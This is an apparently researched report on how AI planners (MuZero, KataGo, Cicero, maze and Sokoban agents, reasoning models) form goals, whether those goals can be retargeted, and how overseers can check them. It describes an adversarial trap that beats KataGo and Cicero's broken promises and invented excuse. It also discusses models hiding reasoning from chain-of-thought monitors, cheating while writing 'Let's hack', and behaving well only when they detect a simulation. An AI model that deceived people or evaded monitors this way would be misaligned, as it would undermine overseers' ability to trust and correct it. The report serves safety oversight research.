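After k imagined moves, the loss compares the predicted reward r with the real reward u. It also compares the predicted value v with z, an estimate of the later results, and the predicted move probabilities p with π, the search's visit counts. No term in the loss compares the hidden state with the board, so two situations that call for the same moves and lead to the same rewards can have the same hidden state, even if they look quite different.

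Suppose engineers trained a delivery robot this way and rewarded it only for delivering parcels. If knocking over a vase doesn't slow the robot down, nothing in training makes its model keep track of vases. The engineers can't count on adding a guardrail against breaking them later, because the predicted states may not show that a vase is about to fall.

In *What Model Does MuZero Learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) also found that the models of trained MuZero agents were poor at evaluating ways of playing that differed from those they had trained on. This limited how much planning could improve the agents' choices. The network's move probabilities reduced the problem by steering the search towards actions for which the model was more accurate. MuZero thus has a built-in preference for familiar plans, much like the penalty that Byrnes describes.

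LeCun's world models keep more information than MuZero's. They are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which turn an observation into an abstract representation and learn to predict the representation of what comes next. They are trained to keep as much information as possible while ignoring details they can't predict. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, compare this to the gas laws, which predict pressure without tracking each molecule. But a detail that is hard to predict, such as a child's sudden movement near a machine, can still matter for safety.

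LeCun also wants the system to search in this abstract space instead of in language. So, as with MuZero, engineers could see the plans and their scores, but they would need other tools to learn what outcome the system predicted for each plan.

Byrnes raised a related difficulty in reply to a reader of his post. If the cost module takes its input from the world model, it has to interpret the world model's representations. These change as the world model learns, while the cost module is supposed to stay fixed. After an update, a guardrail might no longer recognise a person it recognised before. One reader suggested training separate networks to translate the representations into text, and updating the world model slowly enough for people to keep up. Both ideas seem sensible, but they make the guardrail depend on more learned parts.

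World models are also used in conditions they weren't trained for. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a method, developed with LeCun, that lets a world model adjust during planning when something differs from what it predicted, such as an object being lighter than expected. This should make predictions more accurate, but it also means the planner later uses a slightly different model from the one engineers tested.

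Even so, separate modules are useful. In the comments on his post, Byrnes explained that the world model and the critic may each be a trillion unreadable numbers, but engineers know where each module is, what it does and how training updates it. That gives them more ways to intervene. A reader objected that the labels could be misleading, because the critic might learn to do some planning itself. Leela's network looks ahead even though it sits inside a tree search, which suggests that this can happen. Byrnes thinks a hidden planner with its own goals is unlikely in such a system and that engineers could guard against it. He is more worried about the ordinary case where every module does its job and the resulting plan is still harmful.

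### KataGo and the circular trap

Go is a favourable test for a built-in planner because engineers can supply the rules as a perfect world model, and the training objective, winning, is easy to state. KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human, uses the same kind of tree search as AlphaZero. Its main learned part is a network that suggests moves and estimates who will win.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. Like KataGo, their program used a tree search, but it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

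The adversary won with a trick rather than by playing good Go. It let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo could have saved the ring with a few ordinary moves, but it didn't detect the danger until too late and lost a huge number of stones at once. The trick was simple enough for people to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

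More search made KataGo less vulnerable, but the adversary still won about 72 per cent of games when KataGo ran 10 million simulations for each move, down from virtually every game without search. Capturing the ring takes many moves, and most lines of play in the search stop before the capture. The search then relies on the network's evaluation, which rates the doomed ring as safe. The network also determines which moves the search examines first, so the search may spend little time on the moves that would save the stones.

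An earlier version of the attack exploited a different weakness, which was that KataGo sometimes ended the game too early by passing. The researchers added a rule that let KataGo pass only when doing so couldn't change the result, and the adversary then won no games. They could write that rule because passing is a single move that a program can recognise. Nobody had an equally short rule for recognising a large ring of stones that is about to be captured.

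In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three ways of repairing the network instead. After each repair, they trained a new adversary against the program.

| Defence | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers add hand-made examples of the trap to its training | 91% |
| KataGo trains against nine successive adversaries | 81% |
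| A vision transformer replaces the convolutional network | 78% |

The defences worked against some old attacks but not against new ones, and most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. The third result suggests that the weakness isn't specific to one type of network. It may come from learning mostly by self-play, in which neither side has a reason to set such a trap.

The adversaries had unusual advantages, including access to KataGo's network and a huge number of practice games. An ordinary opponent wouldn't discover the trap by accident. But a planner with a flawed guardrail also has access to its own evaluation and can try a huge number of plans. The built-in search gave KataGo correct rules, an easy way to spend more effort on hard positions and a place to insert the rule about passing, but it couldn't correct an evaluation that was wrong about a whole class of positions.

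### Cicero's intentions

Meta's Cicero came closer to LeCun's proposal in that it had to deal with people. Meta introduced it in *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy by Combining Language Models with Strategic Reasoning* (2022). In Diplomacy, a board game, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and they don't have to keep their promises.

Cicero had a planning module separate from its language model. The planner predicted what each player would do from the board and the conversation so far. It then searched for a move that would do well against those predictions while staying fairly close to how people play. It output an "intent", which listed the moves it planned for Cicero and those it predicted or was trying to get from the player Cicero was talking to. The language model wrote messages to fit this intent. Other programs filtered out messages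 that were nonsense, contradicted the intent or seemed likely to harm Cicero's position.

In 40 online games against people, Cicero scored more than twice the average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of players who had played more than one game. Meta described it as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked with. Mike Lewis, one of its developers, said it never intentionally backstabbed anyone, because each message matched its plan at the time. Its plans sometimes changed later.

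Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *AI Deception*, accused Cicero of premeditated deception. In one game, it played France and agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised to help England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and told Germany that England had been fooled. In another game, Cicero's computers went down for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. They also rejected the defence that Cicero had merely changed its mind, because part of making an honest promise is keeping it.

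When these accusations drew press coverage in 2024, Meta replied that Cicero was a research project, trained only to play Diplomacy, and that it had no plans to use the work in products, but it did not answer the accusations themselves. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) had people play two dozen games with Cicero and concluded that it won through strategy and was poor at both deception and persuasion.

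Meta's account and the examples are easier to reconcile given what Cicero's design controlled. Cicero tied its messages to the moves it intended for the current turn. On the next turn, the planner searched again, and its objective included no penalty for breaking a promise. Cicero could therefore attack an ally who had been useful the turn before without breaking any rule. The story about the girlfriend was not about moves, so Cicero's intended moves did not constrain it, and the language model produced something a human player might have written.

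Cicero's separate planner made it easier to investigate than a single network would have been. An engineer who saved its intents could check whether it was already planning to attack England when it promised to help, which the transcript alone wouldn't show. Engineers could also add a guardrail that rejects moves contradicting earlier promises, without retraining the language model. But Cicero made its promises in ordinary English, so a learned component would have to decide what counted as a promise, and a planner that gained from breaking promises would favour moves that broke the ones this component missed.

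## Can the goal of either kind of planner be found and replaced?

If engineers discover that a planner has the wrong goal, the simplest repair is to replace the goal and keep everything else. In LeCun's design they could do this by rewriting the task cost. A trained network has no line of code to rewrite, but the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) that researchers might still be able to do something similar. He calls the idea retargeting the search, and it has three steps:

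1. Find the network's internal concept of what people want it to pursue, such as the user's intention.
2. Find the part of the network that searches for plans.
3. Connect the two, so that the search looks for plans that score well on that concept.

Suppose a network trained to deliver parcels has learned to search for plans that end with a signature on the form, and sometimes forges one. It also represents whether the customer has the parcel. To replace the goal, researchers would disconnect the search from the concept of a signed form and connect it to the concept of the customer having the parcel.

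### What the proposal assumes

Wentworth assumes a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different minds tend to form the same concepts because the structure of the world makes some summaries more useful than others. The gas laws are an example, because molecules collide so chaotically that only a few quantities, such as their total energy, stay useful for prediction. If human intentions can be summarised in a similar way, an AI may learn a concept of them that matches ours. Wentworth also assumes that training produces a general-purpose search, which takes a goal as input and returns a plan, as a route finder takes any two cities and returns a route.

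If both hold, retargeting would eliminate the inner alignment problem, because researchers would set the inner objective themselves. Someone would still have to choose the right target, which is the outer alignment problem. Wentworth also expects that researchers would have to build the target from several of the network's concepts, and repeat the retargeting during training so that a badly aimed system never becomes capable. He wouldn't rely on the method for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

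He adds that if the assumptions fail, the system may not be very dangerous anyway. But that follows only if a system needs this kind of search to be dangerous. The CoinRun agent skilfully pursued a wrong goal, although nobody had shown that it did any search.

Retargeting was still Wentworth's plan in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), but most of his research was on natural abstraction, which he described as unsolved. One reader objected that concepts such as love and humour may be natural for human minds but not for an AI. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) raises the related worry that the network may have the concepts we care about only in a very fuzzy form. This is probably not a problem for a target such as "the customer has the parcel", but it may be for "the customer was treated fairly".

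### How much of the work does the search do?

In the comments on Wentworth's post, Rohin Shah, who had argued with Mikulik about whether search matters, called the proposal an interesting baseline but doubted that the systems we should worry about would contain such a search. A network that can do 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten or even a million, but then most of its skill lies in generating good candidates, and a new way of choosing between them may not change much.

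For example, a delivery network that has learned to suggest fast routes will suggest routes much faster than random ones. If researchers retarget it to avoid crowds, its routes may be no less crowded than random ones, or more crowded if the fast streets are also the busy ones. By the earlier figures for random errors, picking the best of ten would then gain only about 1.5 standard deviations.

Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be picturing a search that tries out whole plans one after another. Better methods build a plan in pieces. A*, the standard algorithm that researchers compared with the Sokoban agent, always extends the partial route with the lowest value of

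$$f = g + h$$

where g is the cost so far and h is an estimate of the cost still to come. Programmers can get h by relaxing the problem, which means ignoring some of its constraints. On the three-by-three board at the start of this report, ignoring the walls leaves a count of the rows and columns to the goal. This puts both left-hand corners three moves away, so A* may waste a step on the upper corner before it finds the route through the lower one.

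If the goal moves to another square, the same rule produces new estimates without any training. The value function for that board was more accurate, because it gave the upper corner its true distance of five, but it worked for only one goal. If the upper corner became the goal, the old value function would still rate that corner worse than the lower one. Shah expected a trained network to contain many shortcuts like this value function, since they save computation.

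Wentworth expects more of the first kind. In a follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), he argues that good heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone with a full diary should start by looking for a free slot, whether she is planning a shopping trip or a holiday.

### Which goal would researchers replace?

It turned out that Shah and Wentworth had been imagining different systems. Shah meant a network that is itself one big search with a single fixed goal, while Wentworth meant a network that reuses a search for different subgoals. For instance, a planner going from Los Angeles to Seattle can first look for a route to Sacramento. In Wentworth's network, training would favour heuristics that work for many goals, which weakens Shah's objection about specialised shortcuts, but researchers would have to work out which of the many goals to replace.

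Suppose an AI assistant is trying to win a research grant. It uses its search to find earlier winners, then to draft a budget, then to arrange a meeting. Researchers who look inside during the second step will find the goal of drafting a budget. If they replace that goal, the assistant will do something else for a while and then go back to pursuing the grant. To avoid this, Wentworth proposed retargeting only the "outermost call", the search whose goal all the others serve, and letting the system choose its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a network could learn this design and saw no strong reason why retargeting it would fail. But he expected real systems to be tuned more closely to their training and to rely less on search.

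Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about whether the method would work on a person, given complete access to the brain. Shah thought it wouldn't, while Wentworth thought it basically would and pointed to a colleague who had dealt with neighbours' complaints, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas. This flexibility shows that people can take on new subgoals, but not that they have one outermost goal that someone could replace, and Wentworth himself says that most people act out of habit most of the time.

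### Telling a chess engine to save its pawns

Another commenter tested the idea on Stockfish, whose search doesn't have to be found because programmers wrote it. What would happen if the programmers wanted the engine to keep as many of its pawns as possible instead of winning?

The search would still run, because the rules of chess haven't changed and the code still lists legal moves and works out the resulting positions. Programmers can also rewrite the rule that scores a finished game. But most lines of play in the search stop long before the game ends, and Stockfish then relies on an evaluation made for winning. Since Stockfish 16.1, which removed the last handwritten evaluation, a neural network has provided it.

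In a made-up chess position, White can give up two pawns for a winning attack (move A) or make a quiet move that keeps all eight pawns for now (move B).

| What the programmers have replaced | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Engine plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the score for finished games | 95% chance of winning | 50% chance of winning | A |
| The evaluation too, with a simple count of pawns | 6 pawns | 8 pawns | B |
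| The evaluation too, with a network trained to predict the final number of pawns | 6 pawns | 3 pawns | A |

In the first row, the engine is still playing to win. In the second, it has the new goal but plays badly, because a simple count doesn't account for the five pawns Black will capture later. Only the third engine pursues the new goal well, and it needed a newly trained evaluation. It also plays the same move as the first engine, so you couldn't tell from this position alone whether the retargeting had worked.

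Programmers would have to replace two other parts of the engine. Stockfish saves time by spending little effort on moves that look bad for winning, so it might hardly examine a move that protects a pawn. Its endgame tables list whether perfect play leads to a win, draw or loss in positions with few pieces, but not how many pawns survive, so programmers would have to compute new tables.

Developers of chess variants already work this way. *Fairy Stockfish NNUE* describes an engine derived from Stockfish that can load different evaluation networks. It also offers special versions for Chinese, Korean and Thai chess. *Variants*, in the python-chess documentation, lists separate endgame tables for ordinary chess and for two variants in which players try to lose their pieces. These games also change some of the rules, so they aren't a pure test of a new goal, but they show how much of an engine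 can stay the same when its knowledge of the game is replaced.

The commenter concluded that finding equally good heuristics for a new goal would probably take a new learning process, and that a retargeted AI would lose to rivals trained for their goals from the start. Another reader answered that the loss of efficiency might not matter if people could retarget all the relevant systems. So how strong the objection is depends partly on how much competition the retargeted AI faces.

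### AlphaZero's goal is in three places

AlphaZero's goal appears in the rule that scores finished games, which engineers wrote, and in the network's value estimate and move probabilities, which were learned in training.

Suppose they replace the scoring rule and somehow obtain a perfect value estimate for saving pawns, but leave the move probabilities alone. In some position, the best move for the new goal looks terrible for winning, so the network gives it a probability of 0.001. The other moves have an average value of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the search counts the value of an untried move as 0. After 800 simulations, the formula that Schrittwieser and colleagues give for the search adds a bonus to the untried move of

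$$1.29 \times 0.001 \times \sqrt{800} \approx 0.04$$

The search always takes the move with the highest score, so it never tries this one. The search would need more than 40,000 simulations before the bonus reached 0.5. The engineers could instead give every legal move the same probability. But with 30 moves and 30 replies to each, there are 900 positions after one move by each side, and 800 simulations wouldn't cover even those.

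In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) used AlphaZero to explore nine variants of chess. In one variant, the pieces move as usual but forcing a stalemate counts as a win instead of a draw, which is close to a pure change of goal. The researchers kept the programmed search and the training settings, but trained a new network from scratch for each variant, for a million steps. They didn't test how well the old network would have done, so their choice doesn't prove that new training was necessary. But one of their examples is an endgame that is drawn in ordinary chess and won under the new rule, so an accurate value estimate for ordinary chess would be wrong there.

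MuZero would be harder to retarget because it would have to play differently to pursue a new goal, and He and colleagues found that its learned world model is unreliable for unfamiliar ways of playing.

Engineers could also edit a value estimate directly instead of training a new one. For planners with a programmed search, a commenter on Wentworth's post favours finding concepts in the world model and setting the value of each one by hand. The commenter lists several unsolved problems. Someone has to decide which concepts deserve which values, and a concept may stop making sense when the planner considers an unusual plan. A system early in its training may not have the concept yet. The system's own intentions may be especially hard to find, because researchers can't show it pictures of them as they could when looking for its concept of a dog.

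### A network that could be led to imaginary cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment with something close to Wentworth's third step on a trained network. The network was an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five area in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

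The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the two. Guessing "cheese" every time would have been right in 71.4 per cent of them. A simple formula based on three distances, including the number of steps to the cheese, was right in 82.4 per cent. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the agent's choice even after accounting for path length, as if nearby cheese attracted the agent even through a wall. The agent therefore seems to have at least two goals, and the maze partly determines which one it follows.

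About halfway through the network, the researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels marked the position of the cheese. They tested these channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40 per cent of cases. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11 per cent, so the channels mostly carry the cheese's position but also affect the agent in some other way.

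They then picked one channel and set a single activation, out of 32,768 in that layer, to a high value. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the square corresponding to the edited activation, though squares far from its usual route to the top right corner were harder to reach. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, which suggests that the network also represents the cheese's location in ways the researchers didn't find.

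This is good evidence that researchers can find something that guides a network towards a goal and use it to steer the network. It is weaker evidence that they can replace the goal, because the edit probably made the network respond as if there were cheese on another square, in which case the agent was still pursuing cheese. Mini and colleagues also didn't show that the network compares plans, so they may have redirected a set of reflexes.

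The researchers tried to strengthen and weaken each goal by changing the network's activations. They calculated the difference between the activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They did a similar calculation for the corner, which was the unwanted goal. Adding that difference drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away.

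### Retargeting an agent with many tasks

*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) aimed to test Wentworth's idea in a richer world. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps on Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent earns rewards for many achievements, some of which depend on others. For example, it needs wood to make a crafting table, and a crafting table to make a pickaxe. Craftax seemed a promising place to look for a small agent that had learned a search that accepts different goals.

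The researcher first trained probes to predict what the agent would do next, such as which item it would gather or craft. These probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation, because the situation usually makes the next sensible step obvious. Steering the agent with the probes' directions didn't make it pursue other goals.

Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent further, rewarding each for only one thing, such as killing cows or making torches, then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1 per cent of the total, was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy at the new task. The changes for two tasks mostly worked together, and the agent pursued both.

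The study interprets these weights as reflexes tied to particular goals, and found no sign of a general search that the agent could aim at any goal. For example, the transplant for coal may just strengthen habits useful for gathering coal. The method also needs a reward for the new goal and 50 million steps of extra training, so it resembles ordinary retraining more than Wentworth's proposal. The agent had reason to do all the tasks in normal play, so the study doesn't show whether the method could give it an unfamiliar goal.

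The Sokoban-playing agent is the most likely to contain a real search, but it prefers short routes because of the order in which it completes them, so a researcher couldn't change that preference in any single place. Its targets are easier to find, but Sokoban has no other goal to give it.

### Is the old goal gone?

Even after a successful edit, the system may have other goals. In a programmed planner, engineers can list the places where the old goal might remain. In AlphaZero, these are the value estimate and the move probabilities. Retraining both for the new goal would remove the old one, though the new training could introduce mistakes. Nobody has such a list for the maze network. Its designers never gave it a goal of reaching the corner, and the researchers noticed that goal only because they moved the cheese.

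As with CoinRun, behavioural tests help only if the tester can guess the leftover goal and build mazes where it conflicts with the new one.

Language models may not be the easiest systems to retarget, even though users give them a new goal with every request. A request may set only a subgoal, like the budget in the grant example. If training has left the model with a broader goal, it could do what each user asks whenever that also serves the broader goal, and a new prompt wouldn't remove that goal. In one experiment, a small-scale parallel, a reward formula led Claude Opus 4.6 to ignore a request for an odd number, but the researchers had written the competing goal into the prompt and knew what to look for.

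Finding a wrong goal can be useful even if researchers can't replace it. One reader of Wentworth's post suggested that developers could retrain the model under different conditions, then check which goal it had learned. Retraining would take more compute than an edit, but it would avoid the chess engine's problem of having heuristics still suited to its old goal, because the new heuristics would develop along with the new goal.

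## How should overseers read and check each kind of planner?

Engineers can correct a planner's goal only if they notice a problem, preferably before the planner acts. One way to notice is to predict its actions from its inner workings. Chung and colleagues tested how well this works for four agents that play Sokoban, in the 2024 study that divided planners into explicit and implicit ones.

### Predicting the next five moves

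The agents were MuZero, Thinker, the DRC and IMPALA. IMPALA is an ordinary reinforcement learning agent that shows no sign of planning. Each agent trained for 25 million steps. For each agent, the researchers then trained a separate predictor network on up to 50,000 of the agent's moves and tested it on 10,000 new ones.

The predictor had to name the agent's next five actions, with no credit unless all five were right. It also had to say whether the agent would step on a particular square within five moves. The researchers had picked this square at random and painted it blue, which didn't affect the game.

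Some predictors saw only the board and the agent's current action. Others also received part of the agent's inner state.

| Agent | Who designed the search | Inner state given to the predictor | Effect on predicting actions | Effect on predicting the blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Engineers | The sequence of moves its search visited most | From 40% to 87% | Clear gain |
| Thinker | Learned | All its imaginary runs, with the summaries | Similar gain | Clear gain |
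| DRC | Learned | Its activations after every tick | Moderate gain | None |
| IMPALA | No search | Activations from one late layer | Moderate gain | None |

Even when given MuZero's plan, the predictor was wrong 13 per cent of the time. One reason is that MuZero searches again after every move, and the new search may produce a different plan.

The moderate gain from the DRC's activations isn't good evidence that the predictor was using a plan, because IMPALA's activations also helped. A network's activations may be easier to learn from than the raw board.

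Chung and colleagues suggest that the activations didn't help with the blue square because it had no effect on the reward, so the networks could ignore it. This would be a serious problem in a real system, because overseers may need warning of events that the designers forgot to include in the reward.

The researchers also tried running the agent in a simulation instead of reading its inner state. They trained a world model alongside the DRC and IMPALA, let each agent play five steps inside it, and gave the result to the predictor. Predictions for these two agents were even better than the predictions for MuZero and Thinker based on their plans, because the world model was almost identical to the real game. This method requires no understanding of how the agent works, so overseers can use it on any policy.

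This method needs a good world model. Chung and colleagues made the model worse by shrinking it, making the agent's moves fail at random a quarter of the time, or showing the agent up to one square away from its true position. The small model predicted that a box would go through a wall and failed to track the blue square.

Predictions of the agent's actions generally lost less accuracy when they were based on its own plans than when they were based on a simulation. A planner with a bad world model still tends to follow its plan, at least for a few moves. An agent in a bad simulation may face boards unlike any it has seen and behave in ways it never would in the real game. For predictions about the blue square, neither method was consistently better.

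Simulation has another weakness as a check on deceptive planners, the systems that worry safety researchers most. Such a planner would have a reason to behave well in a simulation if it could tell the simulation from the real world. Reading its plans would be a better check, if overseers could do it.

### The format of the plan

Thinker learned its search procedure, yet its plans were about as useful to the predictor as MuZero's. Each agent plans in a separate world model, and in this study both models predicted pictures of the board.

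MuZero's usual world model predicts hidden states. Chung and colleagues replaced it with Thinker's world model and added a training term that encouraged accurate pictures, including details that don't affect the reward. They found that this term didn't make the agents play worse.

How readable a plan is may therefore depend more on the format of the world model than on whether the search is built in or learned. The study can't settle this, because it didn't include MuZero with its usual model. The moves in that agent's plans would probably still help to predict its actions, but nothing in its training would make its hidden states track a blue square. The practical lesson for engineers is to train the world model to predict whatever overseers will want to check, even if the agent doesn't need those predictions to earn reward.

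The DRC's poor result also needs qualifying, because later researchers read its plans much better. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, a probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps ahead. Its task was easier in one respect, since it only had to predict the direction in which a box would leave a given square, not the order of the agent's moves. The researchers also had a good idea of what to look for, whereas Chung and colleagues gave a general predictor all the activations and left it to find anything useful.

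The agents also differed in how long they were trained. In the later study, most of the benefit from extra thinking time emerged during the first 70 million steps of training. Chung and colleagues stopped training at 25 million, so their DRC may not have had much of a plan to read.

### Plans written in words

A language model's chain of thought is a third case. Training produced the planning procedure, as in the DRC, but part of the record of that planning is in ordinary language. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this an opportunity for safety and urged developers to preserve it. Their co-authors include Hubinger, Mikulik and Shah, who had disagreed about how much a system's inner search matters.

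A chain of thought can be informative for two reasons. On hard tasks, the model needs it as working memory, because a long series of steps doesn't fit into a single pass through the network. On easier tasks, the model may write out its reasoning only from habit. Monitoring is more dependable on hard tasks, because a model that writes out its reasoning from habit could stop doing so. Models that cheat on a task often state their intention, for instance by writing "Let's hack".

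A monitor is usually another language model that reads the chain of thought and flags anything suspicious. To test one, researchers can put a hint in the prompt and check whether the monitor notices that the model used it. Suppose a model passes a test in 30 per cent of runs without the hint and 80 per cent with it. Then at least 50 of every 80 successes with the hint depend on it, a share R of 62.5 per cent. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) scores the monitor by

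$$\text{score} = \min\left(\frac{\text{share of successful runs with the hint that the monitor flags}}{R},\; 1\right)$$

If the monitor attributes the answer to the hint in 40 per cent of the successful runs, the score is 0.40 / 0.625 = 0.64.

This formula doesn't penalise false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every run would get a perfect score. In some of its tests, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) instead multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears and takes the square root, so a monitor that flags everything scores 0.

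OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a much broader set of 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some add a hint or another influence to the prompt. In others, the model solves a problem with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify which steps it took. In the rest, the monitor has to predict something about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

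In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly and was easier to monitor, but it used more computing power. OpenAI calls the loss in ability from using the smaller model a "monitorability tax". Monitorability changed little over two of the company's large reinforcement learning runs, though two runs are too few to show that this will continue.

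The monitors did very badly on one test of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Asking the model about its behaviour afterwards helped, but mostly because of the reasoning it wrote before replying, which revealed more than the replies did.

Other work gives more reasons to be cautious about written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises experiments in which models used a hint without mentioning it, or kept writing reasoning long after settling on an answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that nobody can directly measure whether a chain of thought matches the model's real reasoning, because that would require fully understanding the network. It proposes checking whether people can follow the text and whether the text includes the reasoning needed for the answer. A model could pass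 both checks and still leave out a motive that the answer didn't require. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that anyone using written reasoning as evidence test whether it represents the model's decision process.

Most of these experiments concern one influence on one answer, so they don't directly measure how much of a long plan a model writes down. OpenAI's tests of solution steps come closest to measuring that.

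A model might also hide its plans on purpose. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats the models' difficulty in controlling their reasoning as reassuring. But *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared 12 models and found that the relation between this control and how well the models could be monitored varied with the task and the test. Developers therefore can't measure one in place of the other.

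If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks harmless, it may learn to leave out the incriminating parts and misbehave anyway. Korbak and colleagues accept that training on the reasoning might sometimes make a model safer, so they ask developers to weigh that benefit against the loss of monitorability. They also want developers to publish monitorability results for each model and use them in decisions, for example by going back to an earlier version if monitorability falls during training.

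New architectures could remove the written record altogether. Some existing models can feed activations back into the network, or run the same layers repeatedly, before writing anything. If a model did all its planning this way, overseers would have to interpret its activations, as they do with the DRC, but without a Sokoban board to help them.

The effect depends on the design. DiffusionGemma produces a whole block of text at once. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that the model was about as easy to monitor as the ordinary Gemma model, even though it wrote less reasoning. This may be partly because it still writes the blocks in order, so each one depends on the text before it.

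Developers already monitor models' written reasoning, but not on its own. OpenAI lists it alongside safety training, behavioural tests and automated code review. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways its pre-release tests hadn't covered. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Monitoring the whole sequence matters for planners because each step of a harmful plan can look innocent by itself.

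### Checking a programmed search

For a planner with a built-in search, an overseer can work through three checks:

1. Record the plans that the search considers.
2. Test the objective and the learned evaluation.
3. Look for further planning inside the network.

The MuZero agent that Chung and colleagues trained on Sokoban takes 100 steps in its world model before each move. Over a 120-move level, that comes to 12,000 imagined steps, which a computer can easily save and search.

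The overseer may need only a small part of this record to forecast the agent's next moves. Chung and colleagues found that the predictor did no better with the three most visited sequences than with one. The rest is useful for finding plans that the agent nearly chose. If a warehouse robot often considered blocking a door and narrowly decided against it, its engineers would want to know before a small change in the task reversed the decision.

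The record can't contain consequences that the world model doesn't predict, so the overseer should compare the model's predictions with what really happens, including details that don't affect the reward. In the Sokoban study, this comparison would have revealed the box going through the wall and the missing blue square.

For the second check, the overseer can start by reading the objective in the code. She then has to test the value estimate, because the search relies on it whenever it stops before the end of a level. She could generate boards, use an ordinary Sokoban solver to find which are still solvable, and check whether the value drops when a box is stuck in a corner.

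Testing only random boards can miss serious errors. KataGo's network, for example, was excellent on ordinary positions but badly wrong about a class of positions that an adversary could reach. The overseer should also search for boards where the value estimate is much too high, since the planner's own search tends to find such errors. This takes more computing time and can still miss a flaw that a longer search would find. It also requires correct answers to compare against, which a solver can provide for Sokoban. For a hospital robot, someone would have to judge how good or bad each outcome was.

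The third check is necessary because a network can learn to look ahead even inside a programmed search, as Leela's did. When it does, the record of the search leaves out part of the planning, and limiting the number of simulations doesn't fully limit how far the system looks ahead. A simple first test is to switch off the search and let the network choose moves alone. If it still solves levels that a careless early push would make unsolvable, overseers have reason to examine it as they would a network that learned to plan by itself.

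### Checking a network that may have learned to plan

With a network like the DRC, the overseer doesn't start with a record. She first has to find out whether there is a plan at all, and the cheapest tests should come first:

1. During training, test whether extra thinking time helps.
2. Probe the activations for a plan.
3. Change the plan and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.
4. Work out from the weights how the network makes the plan.

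Bush and colleagues ran the first test on 50 saved copies of the DRC. Having each copy play 1,000 levels with and without thinking time takes 100,000 games but little human work, and the overseer doesn't need to know anything about the network's internals. Running the test during training can also give an early warning that planning has begun.

Neither a negative nor a positive result on this test settles whether an agent plans. The test would miss the planning that Bush and colleagues found evidence for in a ResNet, because that network has no memory and gives the same answer to the same board however long it waits. Testing only the finished agent can also mislead. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, the benefit of waiting on medium levels slowly declined after about 200 million training steps, perhaps because the agent had become better at deciding for itself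 when to think.

Probing also takes little data if the overseer knows what to look for. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on data from 3,000 games. The difficult part was guessing that the plan would consist of a direction for each square. If a probe finds nothing, the network may still have a plan in a form the overseer didn't look for.

A probe can also find something the agent hardly uses. In the same study of the recurrent network, a probe for which box the agent would push next had an F1 score of 74 per cent. When the researchers used it to edit the activations, the agent did what they intended in only 5.5 per cent of cases on average, or 15.1 per cent by the more generous count. Taufeeque and colleagues later found that the earlier probes for moves relied partly on channels that only correlated with the plan.

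The overseer therefore needs the third step, which takes more work because she has to find or build situations in which the agent could reasonably follow either of two plans. Bush and colleagues built 25 layouts of each type by hand, then rotated and reflected them to make 200 levels. She also has to compare her edits with random ones, because a strong enough change to the activations can make the agent behave erratically. If an edit fails, the agent may not use the information she edited, or it may have rebuilt its old plan from what the edit left unchanged. She can also insert only plans she has thought of.

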